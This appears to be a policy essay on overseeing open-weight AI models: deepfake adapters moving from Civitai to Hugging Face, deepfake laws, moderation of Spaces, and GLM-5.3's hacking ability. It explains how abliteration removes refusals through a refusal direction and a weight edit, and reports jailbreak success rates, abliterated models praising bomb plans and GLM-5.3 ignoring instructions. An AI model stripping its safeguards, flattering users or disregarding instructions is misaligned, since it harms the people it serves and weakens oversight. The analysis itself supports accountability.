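The reporter found the copies with the help of hashes, the kind of short code that the Apertus team planned to use in its output filter. Civitai computed a hash for each model file using a standard method called SHA-256. Identical files always have the same hash, whatever their names, and different files almost never share one. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet with the name, old address and hash of each deleted model. The volunteers had built an index to help people find the disguised copies,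 and it could be searched by the same details. The reporter looked up the deleted models in this index and found the copies' pages on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's rules forbade sexual content made without consent, but the company did not respond to 404 Media. About a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that Transformer had sent the company the addresses of models that clearly broke its rules. Hugging Face removed only some of them, and it did not ban the few users who had uploaded much of the collection.

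### How much the removal achieved

The copies on Hugging Face amount to about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. This is a minimum, because it counts only what one reporter found on one site within two months. The ban still clearly had some effect. One of the volunteers told others that "many thousands" of models could no longer be backed up, and a prolific maker of non-consensual images complained on Telegram that the removals had affected him. People who wanted a deleted model now had to know about the archive, whereas before they could search for it by name on Civitai.

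Later evidence shows that models can remain available after a site removes them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a section of the forum 4chan where people request sexual deepfakes. Posts and the guides they linked to led the researchers to 1,451 models labelled as sexual, nearly all of them on a single archive site. The original host, usually Civitai or Hugging Face, had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but all of them could still be downloaded. The researchers counted only working links, so their sample could not include models that had disappeared completely, and the 63% figure is not the share of deletions that fail.

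Nobody knows whether the ban reduced the number of deepfakes. People had already downloaded the models 14.9 million times, and no one can count the images they make on their own machines. The Oxford data stop in December 2024. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analyses paid requests on Civitai, but its data end in January 2025. To measure the effect, researchers would have to count new images on the same sites before and after the May 2025 ban, and compare the trend with that for images the ban didn't affect.

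On 4chan in early 2026, 56% of the sexual deepfakes showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. This difference doesn't establish that the ban worked, because some of the earlier research covered a marketplace that accepted only celebrities as targets. Newer tools can also work from a single photograph, without a model of the person. Removing likeness models therefore protects famous women, for whom people had made thousands of them, more than it protects someone whose classmate has one picture of her.

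Civitai didn't clear everything from its own site either. Ghosh and colleagues had found that 323 of 4,847 paid requests were for deepfakes. In February 2026, Biometric Update cited an MIT Technology Review report that deepfake requests and the responses to them were still on the site.

### What platforms could catch by sharing hashes

Civitai had the hash of every model it deleted. If it had shared those hashes with Hugging Face, a program could have compared each new upload with them and blocked exact copies, including those called "Test model". This check takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to look at an abusive image. Platforms already do something similar with pictures. StopNCII, which Wagner and Cetinic recommend, lets people compute hashes of their own intimate images so that participating sites can block them.

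Exact hash matching fails if the file changes at all. Editing the description stored in the file, or saving the weights at lower precision, produces a new hash for a model that works the same way. The list would also miss new models trained on the same photographs and models that Civitai never hosted. It would probably have caught most of the 5,000 copies, since the archive's own index depended on matching files. But some uploaders would start altering their files once platforms began to block matches.

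A shared list would also spread mistakes. If Civitai wrongly listed a model, or listed one that another site allows, every participating site might block it automatically. The list would need a published standard, a record of who added each entry and a way to appeal. Civitai's ban on all models of real people would be a poor standard to share, because it would remove the Putin models from every participating site.

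Researchers are working on detection methods that survive small changes to a file. Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for a way to detect adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material without having to generate any images. They trained 957 harmless adapters on subjects such as birds, landscapes and faces, and extracted from each one the main direction in which it pushes the base model's output. Given one adapter from a category and one from outside it, a simple classifier using these directions identified which one belonged about 98% of the time. Adding noise to the weights or storing them less precisely made little difference. The team tested only harmless stand-ins, so it is not yet known how well the method works on real abusive adapters whose makers are trying to hide them.

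*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out what an unlabelled adapter is for. A program searches for the text prompts that best match the adapter's weights, generates images from only the most promising ones, with and without the adapter, and looks for a consistent difference. A moderator could use this to discover that "Test model" draws a particular actress. If the adapter drew a private person, the moderator would see an unfamiliar face and could not tell whether she existed or had agreed to be depicted.

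### Laws against the tool and laws against the image

Criminal law can apply to people who already have the files, even though platforms can't control what they do with them. The main laws in the EU, the UK and the United States differ in whom they apply to.

| Law | Maker of the tool | Hosting site | Person using the tool | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | Yes, when placing a system on the EU market | Probably not, if it only stores files | Yes, but probably not for purely personal use | Probably not |
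| UK offences and Online Safety Act | Not in July 2025; the government later announced an offence | Must act on illegal images | Yes, for creating or sharing images | Yes, if someone uses it to create an image |
| US Take It Down Act | No | Must remove reported images | Yes, for publishing images or threatening to | Only if the user publishes or threatens |

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not sell or release a system for this purpose, or release one without reasonable measures to prevent such output. The European Parliament's *AI Act* adds that the ban also binds deployers, who use such a system under their own authority. The Act exempts purely personal use, so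 a person who makes these images at home would instead be subject to national criminal law.

The duty to include safeguards is the most important part for open-weight models. Even if the developer of a general image generator filters sexual images out of its training data, as the makers of the video model Wan say they did, someone could still add the ability to generate them with an adapter. A regulator or court will have to decide whether a safeguard that users can undo so easily is adequate. It's also unclear whether an adapter counts as an AI system, since it does nothing until someone loads it into a base model.

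British law focuses on people who make or share the images. Transformer reported in July 2025 that sharing such images was illegal in the UK and the United States, that creating them would soon be illegal in the UK, and that neither country had banned distributing the tools. The creation offence has since come into force. In December 2025 the British government announced an offence of making or supplying nudification tools, which edit photographs to make people look naked. For platforms, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 amended the Online Safety Act, and the *Non-consensual Intimate Image Takedown Policy* (2026) of Fanvue, a subscription site, cites it as one basis for the site's removal procedure.

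The Take It Down Act covers unauthorized intimate images, whether authentic or made with AI. People who post them face fines or prison, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The Act also forbids threats to publish them, and since 19 May 2026 sites that host users' content have had to remove such images when someone reports them, according to Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025). A model file isn't an image, so the Act gives a woman no clear right to have a model of her removed, and she has to wait until someone publishes images made with it.

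There has been too little enforcement to judge these laws. The EU ban is days old, and the American duties for platforms have applied for about half a year. At Civitai, the visible effects of the laws have been precautions the company took itself. It cited the Take It Down Act in the week Trump signed it, and in July 2025 it blocked visitors from the UK, which Wagner and Cetinic present as a response to regulation.

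Authorities have found it easier to act against hosted services. In early 2026, French prosecutors, British regulators and 37 American attorneys general turned their attention to Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's xAI. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used it to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI could see those requests and block them for everyone. No company can do that for Stable Diffusion or Wan, the open-weight models that Cui and colleagues found were used to make much of the material on 4chan.

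### Why a criminal ban isn't standing oversight

A criminal ban can bind someone who runs a model alone at home, which no licence or platform rule has done in practice, and it doesn't depend on the developer. But police can usually act only after someone notices a crime, and victims may never find out. Cui and colleagues found that deepfakes of people who weren't famous rarely left the discussion where they first appeared. A conviction also deals with only one offender, and other copies of the model keep working.

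Prosecution might still achieve more than those limits suggest, because a few people do so much of the harm. The most active producer on the 4chan board made 780 of the 24,105 items that Cui and colleagues collected in 41 days. Convicting a handful of such people could reduce the supply and deter others without requiring police to monitor everyone who owns an image generator, which most people would strongly oppose, with good reason.

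Continuing oversight would also cover faults that break no law. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai with the single word "woman" and then "man", using identical settings. The models mostly showed the women naked and the men in professional clothes, and the contrast was sharper than in the Stable Diffusion models that most of them were derived from. The pictures showed no real person, so laws on non-consensual images don't apply. A public body could repeat the test and publish the results, but, as with any open-weight model, it could not correct the copies people had already downloaded.

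## Hugging Face as reviewer of three million models

Civitai specialises in image generation, while Hugging Face, where some of Civitai's deleted models reappeared, hosts almost every kind of AI model. Hugging Face had just over 300,000 models in August 2023 (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating model marketplaces*). By 2026 it had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Gorwa and Veale call it a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many universities and companies publish their models there.

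### The rules and what follows a complaint

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that the policy also prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. People who upload a model that could generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material must first take steps to reduce that risk, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside summary of the rules. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* describes another clause, which lets the company act against content outside the listed categories if developments in AI create new risks.

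Hugging Face can therefore remove nearly any model it wants. But a model that flattered its users or avoided questions about Taiwan would break none of these specific rules.

Anyone can report a repository, the page that holds a model's files and documentation, by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describing the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report then opens a public discussion where the developer can reply. If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible in feeds and trending lists, asking the developer to make it private, or gating it so that people must meet certain conditions before downloading it. The company can also delete the model and suspend the account. Uploaders who disagree can complain by email.

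Public discussions let outsiders see what people have complained about and sometimes why Hugging Face acted. They work much better for a disagreement about a biased language model than for a complaint from a woman who has found a model made to generate fake nude images of her, because her report could lead more people to the file.

A set of discussions is also a poor record of what the company decided, and journalists have had to check old links to find out. A year after the 2025 reports about celebrity deepfake models on the site, most of the accounts that had hosted them still seemed to exist, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. One user was offering more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of people in and around American politics, including sitting members of Congress. The file names showed that the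 adapters were meant for a model used mainly to generate pornography, so a moderator could have seen the problem without running them.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had no content policy when it faced its first well-known dispute over a model. In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for far-right hatred. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post anonymously on the board more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers. When a graduate student gave it harmless tweets to respond to, one reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

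Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment in the model's public discussion. He suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment. The staff eventually blocked all access to the model. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and indeed a researcher could have used GPT-4chan to build a hate speech detector.

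Gorwa and Veale use the case to explain that models are harder to moderate than posts because nobody can read everything a model might produce. Some of that output may be memorised text. Researchers have shown that GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a model readily recites illegal material, the site hosting the model may be liable for hosting that material, just as it would be if the material were in a compressed file.

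A model can also combine facts from many documents into a new statement, such as a biography of a private person. Each document may be harmless, so a moderator might not predict the result even with the whole training set. Someone can also connect a model to an automated account that publishes its output without limit, as Kilcher did, whereas a hateful post is a single item that a site can delete.

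Delangue's first suggestion would have ended the demo but kept the file available. This distinction is sensible because the company has far more control over a model that runs on its own service.

### Stored files and Spaces

Hugging Face can scan a stored model, read its documentation and test it. After someone downloads the file, the company can't take it back or see how they use it.

A Space is a small web application, usually built around a model, that visitors can use in a browser. Hugging Face provides the computers, so it is in a similar position to OpenAI with ChatGPT. It could carry out all four steps of oversight by monitoring how a Space behaves, judging that against its policy, shutting the Space down for everybody, and testing it again after the author had fixed it. However, some Spaces pass requests on to other companies' servers. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests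 Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that the platform, the model's publisher, the application's developer and the company running the model may all be different parties.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a three-part study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined how much of this control anyone was using.

They first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks on 25 June 2026. A language model then checked the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video for moderation. Only 3% showed evidence of checking the output, usually with a standard filter for explicit images. None checked users' prompts or uploaded pictures. A language model can misread code, and this method would miss any safeguard built into the underlying model or running on another company's server.

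The second test covers part of that gap. The researchers gave the models behind the nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated photograph of a woman and asked for the same face and pose without her top. Seven of the nine complied. The request was six words long and did not disguise its purpose, so those seven models probably had no working safeguards against it.

To find out what people ask such tools for, they also published image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages in a week. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising someone in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests concerned recognisable people.

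Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but that's doubtful. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and people who want a fake nude may be more persistent than people who want to remove a background. The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they don't know how many people made the requests. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, 53 requests involving minors in a week, at a few unadvertised Spaces, are a strong reason for the company to check.

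### The company's answer

AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing them on 28 July. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content.

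On 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked what review a Space went through before the public could use it, how many Spaces the company had found that could make such images, and how many it had removed. She also asked how a person depicted in an image could notify the company. She wanted answers by 20 August, but a letter from one senator can't compel a company to reply.

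According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged to WIRED that there was a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

That may be right for a single filter covering everything, since each Space runs its author's own code and handles text and pictures in its own way. Reading every prompt would also intrude on people who use Spaces for ordinary work. But Hugging Face could test the Spaces themselves. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that does this automatically. It ran the prototype on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could produce such images, according to an update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). A moderator could check each result, and Hugging Face could require the author to add a filter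 before reopening the Space.

Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, presents the findings as evidence that the EU's ban on nudification apps will miss tools hosted further upstream. This criticism is stronger for stored files than for Spaces. A Space that undresses people on request is already a working system, even if nobody calls it an app, and a regulator could order its author to add safeguards. It's less clear what the ban requires of Hugging Face as the company providing the computers.

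### Models with their refusals removed

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". That is about 0.2% of all models on the site. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Uploaders choose the tags, so these counts miss any uncensored derivative whose maker didn't label it.

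Abliteration removes refusals without the usual fine-tuning. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal activity largely determines whether it refuses. To find that part, a researcher gives the model some harmful requests and some harmless ones, records its internal activity as lists of numbers, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference points in a "refusal direction". The researcher then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction:

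W′ = W − *r* *r*ᵀ W

W is one of the model's grids of weights, *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and W′ is the edited grid. A program called Heretic automates the process, which can take a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

People disagree about whether abliterated models break Hugging Face's rules. The policy bans models designed for hacking, but a model that has only had its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration turns a model into "an answering machine". He objects to a handful of companies deciding what a model may discuss. Other people quoted by NPR mention legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

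Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. The difference is smaller now that Heretic can remove them with only two lines of instructions. It still matters for the largest models, which need expensive hardware to edit, and for people who would never look for such a tool.

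Removing a model's refusals can also leave other faults in place, such as a tendency to flatter users. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb. The same tendency made GPT-4o irritating, but it is more dangerous in a model that never refuses a request.

The policy's wording seems to favour Weidmann on hacking. The clause about uploaders' duties is less favourable to him, because a capable model without refusals could surely write pro-terror material, and removing its refusals increases that risk rather than reducing it. Hugging Face could apply that clause to many of the 6,500 models. So far it has acted selectively. In October it took down one model marketed for offensive hacking, but it did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had left similar ones online.

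A blanket ban on removing refusals would be a mistake, because it would cover R1 1776, a model from which Perplexity removed refusals about Chinese politics. GitHub, the main site for sharing software, considers how a project is configured and marketed, among other factors, when deciding whether its purpose is to make prohibited material. Hugging Face could reasonably use the same test, though the test would encourage uploaders to write bland descriptions.

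### Reviewing only the popular models

Nobody could examine 3 million models closely. A common proposal is to review only the most popular ones, on the grounds that a small number of models probably account for most use. How well this would work depends on how unevenly downloads are spread across models.

For a rough estimate, suppose that downloads fall steadily with rank, so that the model in position *k* gets 1/*k*ˢ times as many downloads as the most popular one. If *s* is 1, the tenth model gets a tenth as many as the first. A larger *s* means that the leading models dominate more. The share of all downloads that go to the top *K* of *N* models is then

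(1 + 1/2ˢ + … + 1/*K*ˢ) ÷ (1 + 1/2ˢ + … + 1/*N*ˢ)

If a review takes two working days and a reviewer works 220 days a year, each reviewer can complete 110 reviews a year. If employing a reviewer costs $150,000 a year, each review costs about $1,360. The table applies these assumptions to 3 million models.

| Models reviewed | Share of downloads, *s* = 0.8 | Share, *s* = 1 | Share, *s* = 1.2 | Reviewers | Cost per year |
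|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 9% | 33% | 67% | 1 | $0.14 million |
| Top 1,000 | 16% | 48% | 81% | 9 | $1.4 million |
| Top 10,000 | 29% | 63% | 90% | 91 | $13.6 million |
| All 3 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | About 27,000 | $4.1 billion |

These figures are illustrative and vary greatly with *s*. Many uploads are probably tests or duplicates that hardly anyone downloads, which would make the right-hand column more realistic. Hugging Face shows a download figure on each model's page, so it could easily replace the assumed curve with real data.

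The costs are less uncertain. Two days is enough to run a prepared set of tests and write up the results, but not to attack a model by fine-tuning it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A ten-day review would cost five times as much. The figures also leave out computing costs and assume that each model needs only one review a year, although new models keep entering the list.

Still, nine people could plausibly review the top 1,000 models. Reviewing the top 10,000 would take more staff than the 72 people who work on regulation, compliance and safety at the EU's AI Office. In the middle case, where *s* is 1, the first 1,000 reviews would cost about $28,000 for each percentage point of downloads covered, and the next 9,000 would cost about $830,000 per point.

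### What a popularity list would miss

Lambert and Brand explain that download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Airbnb, for example, needed to download Qwen only once to run its assistant. A Space can fetch a model when it starts and then serve thousands of visitors who never download anything. A reviewer would get a better ranking by combining downloads with visits to Spaces and usage figures from the companies that sell access to models.

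Copies also split a model's download count across several pages. If 20 people upload compressed versions of the same derivative and each version gets 5,000 downloads, the total is 100,000, but no page shows more than 5,000. Reviewers could use the labels that name a model's parent to add up the downloads for each family of models, but they would miss unlabelled copies, such as many of those from Civitai.

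Models with few downloads can also add up to a large total. If the 6,500 uncensored models averaged 800 downloads a month, few of them would look important, but together they would have 5.2 million, about as many as gpt-oss-120b had in early September 2026.

The bigger difficulty is that popularity is a much better guide to some risks than to others. If a model flatters people or repeats government propaganda, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so it makes sense to start with the most popular models. But an adapter that makes fake nude images of a particular woman can seriously harm her even if only one person uses it. The same is true of a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers. Reviewers would do better to look for those models by what they can do and how their makers advertise them. Under the same assumptions, reviewing all 6,500 tagged models would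 take 59 people and cost $8.9 million a year, though an automatic test could reduce that considerably.

### Who oversees the reviewer

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the site will remain open to models from every developer and that users won't need Nvidia's processors. He also says Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things. Money shouldn't be an obstacle, since a year of reviews for the top 10,000 models, at $13.6 million, would cost about 0.1% of the purchase price. It would have been a heavy expense for Hugging Face alone, whose revenue had only recently reached a rate of $100 million a year.

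The purchase also gives the reviewer a conflict of interest. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models, and its subsidiary would decide how prominently to show those models and whether to act on complaints about them. Nvidia also sells the processors on which many people run open models, so it has a reason to keep as many models available as possible. There is no evidence that it has interfered with moderation, and it may have good commercial reasons not to. But Huang's assurances are about access and choice of hardware, and he doesn't propose any outside check on how the site judges models.

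The EU's Digital Services Act provides one outside check by requiring hosting services to accept notices about illegal content and to give uploaders reasons when they remove something. Bada (2026) explains in *Bruxelles s'apprête à classer ChatGPT et Roblox parmi les plateformes à risque* that the strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and that platforms above that number answer mainly to the European Commission instead of a national regulator such as Arcom. Lellouche (2026) reports in *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés* that the Commission placed ChatGPT in this group as a very large search engine in August 2026, along with Reddit and Roblox.

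Hugging Face probably falls well short of the threshold of 45 million users in Europe. It has 18 million users worldwide, although the law's definition of a user may also include visitors who only browse. Counting visitors is an odd way to measure the site's reach, because its files end up inside other companies' products. Someone who chats with Airbnb's assistant, for example, doesn't count as a Hugging Face user.

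The Act is also mainly concerned with illegal content. A regulator can use it against models made for sexual abuse, but not against a legal model whose defaults are politically slanted or flattering. Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that sites like Hugging Face fell between the rules for platforms and the rules for AI, and that is still largely true for ordinary defaults.

A publicly accountable review panel could fill some of the gap. It would need a published standard that separates illegal material, which the site must remove, from faults that need only a warning. Without that distinction, officials could use the panel to remove models for political reasons. The panel would also need a legal right to obtain gated and deleted files, as well as Hugging Face's figures on how people use Spaces. It could publish its test results next to the download button, where developers would see them before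 choosing a base model. Uploaders would need a way to appeal, and people depicted in deepfakes would need a way to complain privately.

Funding for the reviewers should not depend on Nvidia's goodwill. Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can fund fairly independent criticism, but Meta set it up voluntarily. The EU's system for very large platforms is a better precedent because it makes them pay a fee towards their own supervision. A similar fee could pay for the nine reviewers needed for the top 1,000 models, and a few more to follow up complaints and look for dangerous models that few people download.

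The panel's orders would be most effective for Spaces, because Hugging Face could stop a Space immediately and the panel could confirm that it had. For a stored model, the panel could have the file removed or a warning added to its page, but people who had already downloaded the model might never see the warning.

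## GLM-5.3 after its release

The Chinese company Z.AI, also called Zhipu, announced the language model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It published the weights on 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze. By the end of October, American and Japanese government agencies had tested the model's ability to hack, Hugging Face had taken down a modified version made for attacks, and a security company had linked GLM-5.3 to hacks of South Korean banks.

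GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, more than six times as many as gpt-oss-120b. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it shares its underlying model with GLM-5.2, released in June, and every improvement came from later training. Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 therefore already had the model needed to build GLM-5.3, though only a well-equipped laboratory could have repeated the training. Tests of GLM-5.2 gave little indication of what that training would add. In July, CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

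Z.AI writes that GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the ability can't have been a complete surprise. Citing the risk, Z.AI at first gave access only to selected security partners. It planned to hold back the weights for two weeks but published them three days early.

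The licence is almost identical to the permissive MIT licence but adds one condition. A company that sells access to models must pass a Z.AI security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $10 billion over any 12 months. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The condition is a strange security measure because it applies to giant cloud companies, which can afford to monitor misuse, but not to small hosts that may not monitor anything. It also doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a version with 321 billion weights that Z.AI published under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the full model.

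### Tests of its hacking ability

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to make it do what an attacker wants. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at 130 of the 869 exploit tasks in ExploitGym within the longer of two time limits, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2, a large increase in two months. Z.AI gives a score of 293 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Noze points out that Z.AI adjusted the time limits for each model's speed and apparently took the American models' scores from elsewhere, so this second comparison is rough.

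On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). It found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Anthropic had considered that ability dangerous enough to limit Mythos Preview to trusted defenders.

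In tests on known browser vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12% of attempts, as Stokel-Walker reported. That sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would give a chance of

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%

of at least one success. The real figure is probably lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same hard vulnerabilities.

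Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. After the researchers removed GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The House Committee on Homeland Security says that removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing power.

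Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has argued for restrictions on dangerous models, so its conclusions deserve some suspicion. But others broadly agree with its assessment of the model's capabilities. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places the model six to seven months behind the best closed models. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

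Public bodies in two countries could therefore evaluate the model within about two months, but by then Z.AI could no longer withdraw the weights. Their evaluations also focused on hacking, whereas Irregular noticed that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, a more ordinary fault.

### One derivative removed

The model marketed for hacking that Hugging Face removed in early October was a derivative of GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards. In the uploader's own tests, this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's derivative, described as built for attacks, was also still available, and its makers claimed to have tested it by producing malicious software.

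The advertised purpose can't fully explain the removal, since the second uploader also advertised attacks. Perhaps nobody had reported that model, or the company was still deciding whether to remove it.

As with Civitai's deleted models, anyone who had a copy could upload it somewhere else. ModelScope, a Chinese hosting platform, operates under different laws, and anyone using a private server needs no platform's permission. Sharing hashes would help only if other hosts were willing to remove such models.

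### The signals Z.AI proposes to watch

Later that autumn Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They call monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped". They suggest three indirect sources of information but admit that these don't solve the problem.

A developer can learn about likely misuse of GLM-5.3 from abuse of comparable hosted models. If criminals keep asking a hosted model to write a particular kind of malicious program, some are presumably asking GLM-5.3 for the same thing. The hosted model's operator would have to share what it sees, perhaps with a competitor. The evidence is also biased, because people who most want to avoid detection have good reason to run a private copy. A developer can therefore use it to identify kinds of misuse but not to estimate how common they are.

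Developers can also monitor derivatives on public sites. Z.AI's page on Hugging Face has listed 3 fine-tuned versions of GLM-5.3 and 37 compressed ones. If a basic review of each took two working days, one person could examine all 40 in 80 working days. A company of Z.AI's size could easily manage that, and a public body could too. The review would still miss unlabelled and private derivatives.

The remaining source is a shared system for reporting warnings and incidents. If a bank found that an attacker had used a derivative of GLM-5.3, it could alert other banks, the developer, hosting platforms and the authorities. Such a system could limit the spread of an attack, but only after somebody noticed it. Companies may also keep quiet about embarrassing breaches, so a voluntary system would probably need some legal protection for those who report them.

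The framework presents GLM-5.3's release as an example of good practice because Z.AI let vetted partners test the model before publishing its weights. This gave the partners a short head start. The release is harder to reconcile with another recommendation in the framework, that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than hosted ones. GLM-5.3 had abilities that Anthropic had recently judged too dangerous for general release even in a hosted model.

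Z.AI can reasonably argue that GLM-5.3 did not introduce a wholly new danger, because by August American companies were selling access to models that scored higher on ExploitGym. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3. But those companies monitor their customers and can close their accounts, which nobody can do to a person with a private copy. In the framework, comparison with existing tools is only part of a risk assessment, because people can change an open model after release.

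### What American export law can reach

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order worked because Anthropic was running the models and could turn them off.

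An equivalent order about GLM-5.3 would do very little. Z.AI is a Chinese company, so an American who downloads the model is importing it. American export rules also generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain freely. Z.AI is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what people may supply to listed organisations without a licence. The listing could make it harder for Z.AI to get American processors for its next model, but it doesn't affect copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

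Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. With GLM-5.3, the most obvious one is the hardware needed to run it. The United States can restrict exports of advanced processors and regulate American companies that rent them out. It has less influence over Chinese hardware, and the model card includes instructions for running GLM-5.3 on Huawei's Ascend processors.

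The Entity List could also interfere with Z.AI's own licence. If Z.AI's security review required an American cloud company to hand over controlled technical information, that company might need a US government licence to take part in the review. It could choose not to offer GLM-5.3, which would move customers to smaller or foreign hosts. American officials would then have less influence over how people used the model.

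### Z.AI's duties in the European Union

Z.AI is almost certainly the provider of GLM-5.3 under the EU AI Act. The company published the model under its own name where Europeans can download it, and the licence lets them use it. Z.AI released the model after August 2025, so the company's duties as provider applied immediately.

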